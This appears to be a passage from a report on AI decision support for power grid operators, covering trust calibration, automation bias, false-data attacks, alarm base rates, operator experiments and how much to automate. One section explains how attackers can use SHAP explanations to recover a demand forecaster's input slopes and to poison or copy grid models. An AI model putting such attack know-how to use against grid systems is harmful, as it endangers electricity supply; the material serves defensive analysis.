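Even with these safeguards, the operator has to decide whether to follow each recommendation, reject it or check it first. The right choice depends on how reliable the tool is at that moment, and an attack can reduce that reliability without any visible sign.

### Trust, reliance and automation bias

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) treats trust as an attitude, roughly the belief that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could come to harm. Reliance is the person's behaviour, which can differ from their trust. An operator who doubts a forecast may still use it because there is no time to make another, and an operator who trusts it may check it anyway because company rules require this.

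Trust is calibrated when it matches what the tool can do. Operators who trust a tool too much accept bad recommendations, and those who trust it too little reject good ones. Lee and See add that trust should change with the circumstances. An operator who trusts a demand forecaster equally on an ordinary Tuesday and in a record heatwave may trust it too little on the Tuesday and too much in the heatwave, even if that level of trust matches the tool's average performance.

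Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a tool's output instead of checking for oneself. Suppose that in the city example a tool recommends lowering generator B to 20 MW, while a separate meter shows the city using 120 MW. An operator who follows the advice despite the meter makes an error of commission, while one who misses an overload because the tool gave no warning makes an error of omission.

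### Why a good record is not enough

Suppose a topology tool recommends a switching plan every hour. A sound plan saves €600 of redispatch, while a bad one costs €400,000 because customers lose power. If $r$ is the chance that the plan is sound, accepting it without a check pays off on average only if

$$600\,r > 400{,}000\,(1 - r)$$

so $r$ has to exceed 99.85 per cent. The tool has been right 99.9 per cent of the time for several years. An operator who went by that record would accept every plan.

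But the record comes from hours without an attack. What the operator needs to know is the tool's reliability in the present situation, $s$:

$$r(s) = \big(1 - a(s)\big)\, r_0(s) + a(s)\, r_1(s)$$

Here $a(s)$ is the chance that an attack is under way, $r_0$ is the tool's reliability without an attack, and $r_1$ is its reliability during one. Past performance can be used to estimate the average of $r_0$, but not $r_1$. The attacker also influences $a(s)$ by choosing when to act.

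Suppose attacks affect 0.1 per cent of hours, or about nine hours a year, and the tool is right in only 20 per cent of them. Its average reliability over the year falls only slightly, to 99.8 per cent. But if the attacker concentrates all nine hours of attacks in the 100 hours when the grid is under most strain, the tool is right only about 93 per cent of the time in that period. It works as well as ever for the rest of the year, so operators see no sign of the problem in their daily work.

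An independent check that costs €1,000 in staff time would prevent an average loss of €400 in an ordinary hour and about €28,000 in a strained one. The company should therefore check the tool most carefully when the grid is under strain, which is also when its staff have the least time.

### Can operators spot bad advice?

Operators judge a tool's advice by its record and by their own detailed knowledge of their part of the grid. Many would notice advice to disconnect a line that a hospital depends on. This limits what an attacker can achieve, because a false recommendation has to look reasonable to an expert.

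An operator's judgement is a weaker defence against an attack designed to look normal. In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, a paper from the French transmission company RTE, Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) explain that operators use fast, intuitive thinking in familiar situations and slow, deliberate thinking when something looks unusual. Experience improves their intuition, but it can also make them overconfident and more likely to miss an unusual detail. If false readings resemble an ordinary evening, nothing prompts the operator to switch to deliberate thinking.

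The paper also lists biases that can affect the operator's judgement, including anchoring, which means relying too much on the first piece of information. An operator who has just read a forecast of 100 MW may take a meter reading of 110 MW as a small deviation, when the true demand is 120 MW.

Time also limits how many recommendations an operator can check. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, assume that an operator ideally needs 35 minutes' warning to study a problem and make an informed decision. If each study takes that long, an operator who does nothing else can complete 20 in a 12-hour shift. A tool that gives advice every five minutes makes 144 recommendations in that time, so the operator can properly study about one in seven, and will probably choose those that look odd.

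### What an alarm means

A detector of false data could help the operator choose. Suppose again that attacks affect 0.1 per cent of hours. The detector catches 94 per cent of them and raises a false alarm in 2 per cent of normal hours. These rates sound good, but the chance that an alarm is genuine is

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.94}{0.001 \times 0.94 + 0.999 \times 0.02} \approx 0.045$$

or 4.5 per cent. In 100,000 hours there would be 100 hours with an attack, and the detector would catch 94 of them. It would also raise 1,998 false alarms in the other 99,900 hours. About one alarm in 22 would be genuine.

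Over a year this comes to 183 alarms, eight of them genuine. An operator on shift for a fifth of the year would see about 37 alarms, one or two of them genuine. After dozens of false alarms, operators may stop investigating alarms carefully, which is known as alarm fatigue. If they ignore half the alarms, they will respond to only 47 per cent of attacks, although the detector still catches 94 per cent.

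A less sensitive detector could therefore be more useful. If the company accepted a detection rate of 80 per cent in return for a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, it would get about 16 alarms a year, seven of them genuine. It would miss roughly one more hour of attack each year but avoid more than 160 false alarms.

A second detector with the original rates would also help. If both raised an alarm, the chance of an attack would be 69 per cent, provided their errors were independent, which is unlikely if both read the same measurements.

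How likely an alarm is to be genuine also depends on when it occurs. If attackers strike only in the 100 most strained hours of the year, an alarm in one of those hours is genuine 82 per cent of the time, and every alarm in the other 8,660 hours is false. A company can't know attackers' plans this precisely, but it has good reason to take alarms more seriously when the grid is near its limits.

Even an alarm that is probably false can be worth acting on. Suppose an alarm about tomorrow evening's demand forecast has a 4.5 per cent chance of being caused by a genuine attack. In the example from the third section, starting an extra generating unit cost €15,000 and a power shortage cost €400,000. If an attack would always cause that shortage, the expected loss from ignoring the alarm is about €18,000, slightly more than the cost of starting the unit. Telephoning to confirm the weather forecast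 would cost less than starting the unit.

### Tools that warn of their own failures

A tool could also warn the operator when it is likely to be wrong. RTE's 2021 contest tested this with topology agents from about 100 participants. The agents had to keep a simulated grid running and send an alarm when they had little confidence in their own actions. The grid was about a third of a 118-node test grid, divided into three regions, and each alarm had to name the region where the agent expected trouble.

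Marot and colleagues did not involve any operators, but represented the operator's attention as a budget of at most three units. Each alarm used one unit, the budget recovered by 1.5 units a day, and an agent with less than one unit left could not send an alarm. This discouraged agents from sending alarms all the time.

If the grid failed, an alarm counted only if the agent had sent it between 10 and 60 minutes beforehand. The published scores fit the rule

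$$100 \left( 1 - \Big( \frac{m - 35}{25} \Big)^2 \right)$$

where $m$ is the number of minutes' warning. (The paper prints the formula without the square, but its results match only the squared version.) Naming the wrong region cost a third of the points. An alarm 45 minutes ahead therefore scored 84 with the right region and 56 with the wrong one. A failure without a timely alarm scored −200.

The two best agents each kept the grid running in 16 of 24 week-long scenarios. The winner gave timely warning of five of its eight failures, and the runner-up did so for four of its eight. Judging by the scores, only one of these nine warnings named the right region, while guessing would have got about three right.

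The winner sent roughly 80 alarms over the whole test, an average of 0.63 a day, to give those five timely warnings. Some of the other alarms may have marked real dangers that the agent then dealt with. The runner-up sent more alarms and spent 10 per cent of the time without enough budget for another. In one scenario, it sent an alarm 75 minutes before a failure, too early to count, and then could not send a second.

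In a further test, Marot and colleagues applied the same simple alarm rule to an agent that never acted and to an expert agent that chose its actions by simulation. The rule gave timely warning in 14 of 24 month-long scenarios for the passive agent and 10 for the expert. When they extended the rule to simulate possible line outages, the figures rose to 21 and 13. When an agent handles the obvious dangers, its remaining failures have less obvious causes and are harder to predict. This is a problem for operators, who will probably trust the more capable agent more.

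As in the 2020 contest, the opponent only disconnected lines, and the agents could see each outage. False readings would affect the alarms too, because they depend on the same observations as the agents' actions. If every line appears well below its limit, an agent has no basis for signalling low confidence. A low-confidence warning is therefore useful, but its absence doesn't show that a recommendation is safe.

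### Experiments with people

Two experiments tested how people work with AI advice. Neither involved grid operators at work or included an attack, so they offer only indirect evidence about dispatch centres.

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, tested an AI assistant in a simulated chemical plant control room. They report 47 participants but give group sizes of 23 and 25, which add up to 48. Both groups had written procedures on screen. One group also had the assistant, which identified the cause of a fault, sometimes before the alarm, and recommended actions, including exact control settings. Each participant worked through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes, in which equipment such as a pressure controller or a nitrogen valve failed.

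The group with the AI system reacted faster, recovered from faults sooner and followed the prescribed actions more accurately. It also had fewer alarms and reported a lower workload. But it had lower situational awareness, meaning its understanding of what was happening in the plant, and a lower overall performance score. The groups hardly differed in how well they recovered from the faults or how serious the consequences were. When many alarms arrived at once, participants with the AI system found it hard to bring the plant back to normal and to follow the recommendations precisely.

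According to the paper's abstract, the system increases situational awareness, which doesn't match this comparison. Within the AI group, operators who followed the system's advice more closely tended to have better awareness, but this may only be because people who understood the situation found the advice easier to follow. Eye tracking showed that the AI group looked more at the suggestions than at the procedures. This is efficient when the suggestions are right, but an operator who has stopped looking at the underlying information will find it hard to notice when they are wrong.

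In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) tested whether the order of information makes a difference. They recruited 90 people online for each of two phases. Participants had to decide whether to land a probe on Mars. They judged the planned route themselves, then saw the computer's judgement and gave a final answer. Some groups first saw information about the weather, the satellites and the angle of entry, while others went straight to the planned route. The computer was right every time in the first phase and 60 per cent of the time in the second, where it failed under a condition that participants didn't know about.

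People who saw the background information first made better judgements, both before and after seeing the computer's advice. They were also better at recognising when the computer was wrong, and their trust matched its reliability more closely. A dispatch centre could show the operator current demand, weather and outages, and ask for a rough estimate, before displaying a recommendation. This would also make the operator less likely to anchor on the recommendation.

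The benefit might be smaller in a dispatch centre. Participants had no time limit, and their computer was wrong in four cases out of ten, which gave them many chances to learn when it failed. With a tool that is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations, an operator who receives 144 per shift would see an error about once every seven shifts. If an attacker has falsified the demand reading, showing that reading to the operator first makes the false recommendation more convincing.

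Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe another approach, from AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for electricity grids, railways and air traffic. A tool can present evidence for and against several options, as GridOptions does, instead of a single recommendation that the operator can only accept or reject. This is meant to keep operators from relying on the tool too much or too little. The argument is sensible, but experiments with operators are needed to show whether they catch more bad plans this way.

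Rejecting advice also costs money. In the switching example, an operator who rejects 100 sound plans a year wastes €60,000. Abbas and colleagues cite an experiment in which 32 graduate students handled faults in a nuclear power plant with a decision-support system. The system reduced both their errors and decision time by 25 per cent. A company that refused all such tools because of possible attacks would lose benefits like these every day.

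### What explanations can give away

Explanations may help with this problem, since an operator who knows why a tool recommends something can judge whether the reason makes sense. In the chemical plant experiment, participants who found the AI system easier to understand had better situational awareness.

An explanation of a forecast shows how the model used its input, not whether the input is true. Suppose an attacker raises tomorrow's temperature in a weather feed, and the model predicts low demand. The explanation will be that demand is low because the evening is mild. This accurately describes the model's reasoning, and it could persuade an operator who doubted the forecast to accept it.

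Some explanations are also unstable. Two common methods, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. Srivastava and colleagues point out that small changes in the input can make these methods produce very different explanations. An attacker might therefore be able to change the stated reason while leaving the recommendation almost the same. Srivastava and colleagues consider these methods unsuitable for urgent, high-stakes decisions.

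Explanations can also help the attacker directly. *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids* (Sánchez Collado, 2026) used them to choose more effective changes to a model's input, to poison training data more efficiently and to copy models. The tests covered systems that detect intrusions, classify disturbances in power quality and interpret industrial camera images. They did not cover forecasters or OPF proxies, but the same reasoning applies to them.

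In the third section's example, a demand forecast falls by 4 MW for each degree warmer tomorrow is. If tomorrow will be 5 degrees warmer than average, a SHAP explanation would show temperature contributing −20 MW. Dividing −20 by 5 gives the slope the attacker needs. For a model with 120 temperature inputs, estimating every slope from queries took 240 forecasts, but if the model is a simple weighted sum, one full explanation reveals them all. With a neural network, the explanation would be only a rough guide to the slopes.

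Sánchez Collado notes that European transparency rules may spread explanations to outside auditors and system integrators, which gives an attacker more places to find them. A grid company can reduce this risk without withholding explanations from its operators. It can give outsiders less detail, protect stored explanations as carefully as the model itself, and show operators where each important input came from.

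### What happens when many companies use AI?

So far the question has been whether one operator should trust one tool. In *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) simulated a grid in which many participants use AI. The participants were power generators and load aggregators (companies that buy power for groups of customers). Each tried to maximise its own payoff, but all faced a heavy penalty if generation didn't match demand.

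The players took turns at random to change their output or consumption. Player $i$ chose option $a$ with probability

$$\Pr(a) = \frac{\exp\big(T\,u_i(a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(T\,u_i(a')\big)}$$

where $u_i(a)$ is the player's payoff from that option, given what the others are doing. A large $T$ makes the best option very likely, but a poor one always has some chance. Players with AI could consider every possible option, and the others only options close to their current one.

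Tapia and colleagues ran each setting 50 times, for 1,000 turns per run. With a few AI users, total welfare rose to near its highest level and stayed there. As the number of users grew to 6, 10 and 12 generators, with an equal number of aggregators, more of the simulations fell into a much worse state and did not recover.

The range of options caused this. Suppose a generator should stay at 50 MW. A player limited to changes of 10 MW might occasionally choose 40, which another such player could correct in one turn. A player with no limit might choose 0, which would take five others to correct. If some of those also make large mistakes, the system may never recover. Players without AI acted as a buffer because their mistakes were small.

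AI in general did not cause this decline. Tapia and colleagues also tested faster decisions, more reliable communications and a greater likelihood of choosing the best option, and none of these led to the same decline. Limiting everyone to nearby options prevented the collapse, but welfare then settled lower than when a few players were unrestricted. The model has no overloaded lines and no attacker, and the researchers could not fully reproduce the results of the earlier study it builds on. Their study is a working paper, and they present the findings as a reason for more research.

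The players in the simulations are not people on shift in a dispatch centre, although RAND, the American research organisation that published the paper, calls them "grid operators" in its summary for general readers. The simulations therefore don't show that operators perform worse with AI, but they do support limits on how far a tool can change a generator's output in one step. RAND also recommends test environments where companies can try AI tools before using them on the grid, and a duty to report their use.

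### Advice, limited automation or full automation

The argument for limiting these tools to advice is largely about responsibility. In their 2020 paper, Marot and colleagues argue that running a grid requires coordination, accountability and the ability to explain decisions, which only people can reasonably provide at present. They borrow a scale from public transport that runs from manual driving to trains with no staff on board, and place their assistant closest to semi-automatic operation. The operator stays in charge, while the assistant filters information, recommends actions and warns of their consequences.

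The paper also warns of deskilling. If a tool handles the routine work, operators get less practice, yet they have to take over in the hardest situations. The paper therefore recommends regular training and manual problem-solving. A dispatch centre worried about attacks could add exercises with false readings to this training, since operators may never knowingly encounter an attack in ordinary work.

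Limiting a tool to advice is a weak safeguard if the operator has no time to check the advice. An operator who approves 144 recommendations in a shift is formally in control of all of them, even after studying only 20. Marot and colleagues say that operators can no longer supervise everything on dozens of screens as the grid becomes more complex. A company that wants operators to study recommendations before approving them has to ask them to make fewer decisions.

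Full automation avoids this bottleneck and is the only option when a response is needed within a fraction of a second. Abbas and colleagues propose a system that predicts from the control room's logs when an operator is about to fail and suggests letting the AI take over part of the work. That could help someone overwhelmed by alarms. It would also give an attacker a new target, because a flood of false alarms might persuade the operator to hand control to the AI just when its data are wrong.

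Limited automation suits small decisions that the company can reverse quickly, such as generator adjustments within the limits described in the previous section. Those limits help less with unit commitment, but the company usually has time to check the tool's output against a conventional calculation and a second forecast, so there is a stronger case for using the tool only for advice. Where no person could react in time, a conventional protection scheme with simple, tested rules is easier to justify than a learned controller whose behaviour under attack nobody has measured.
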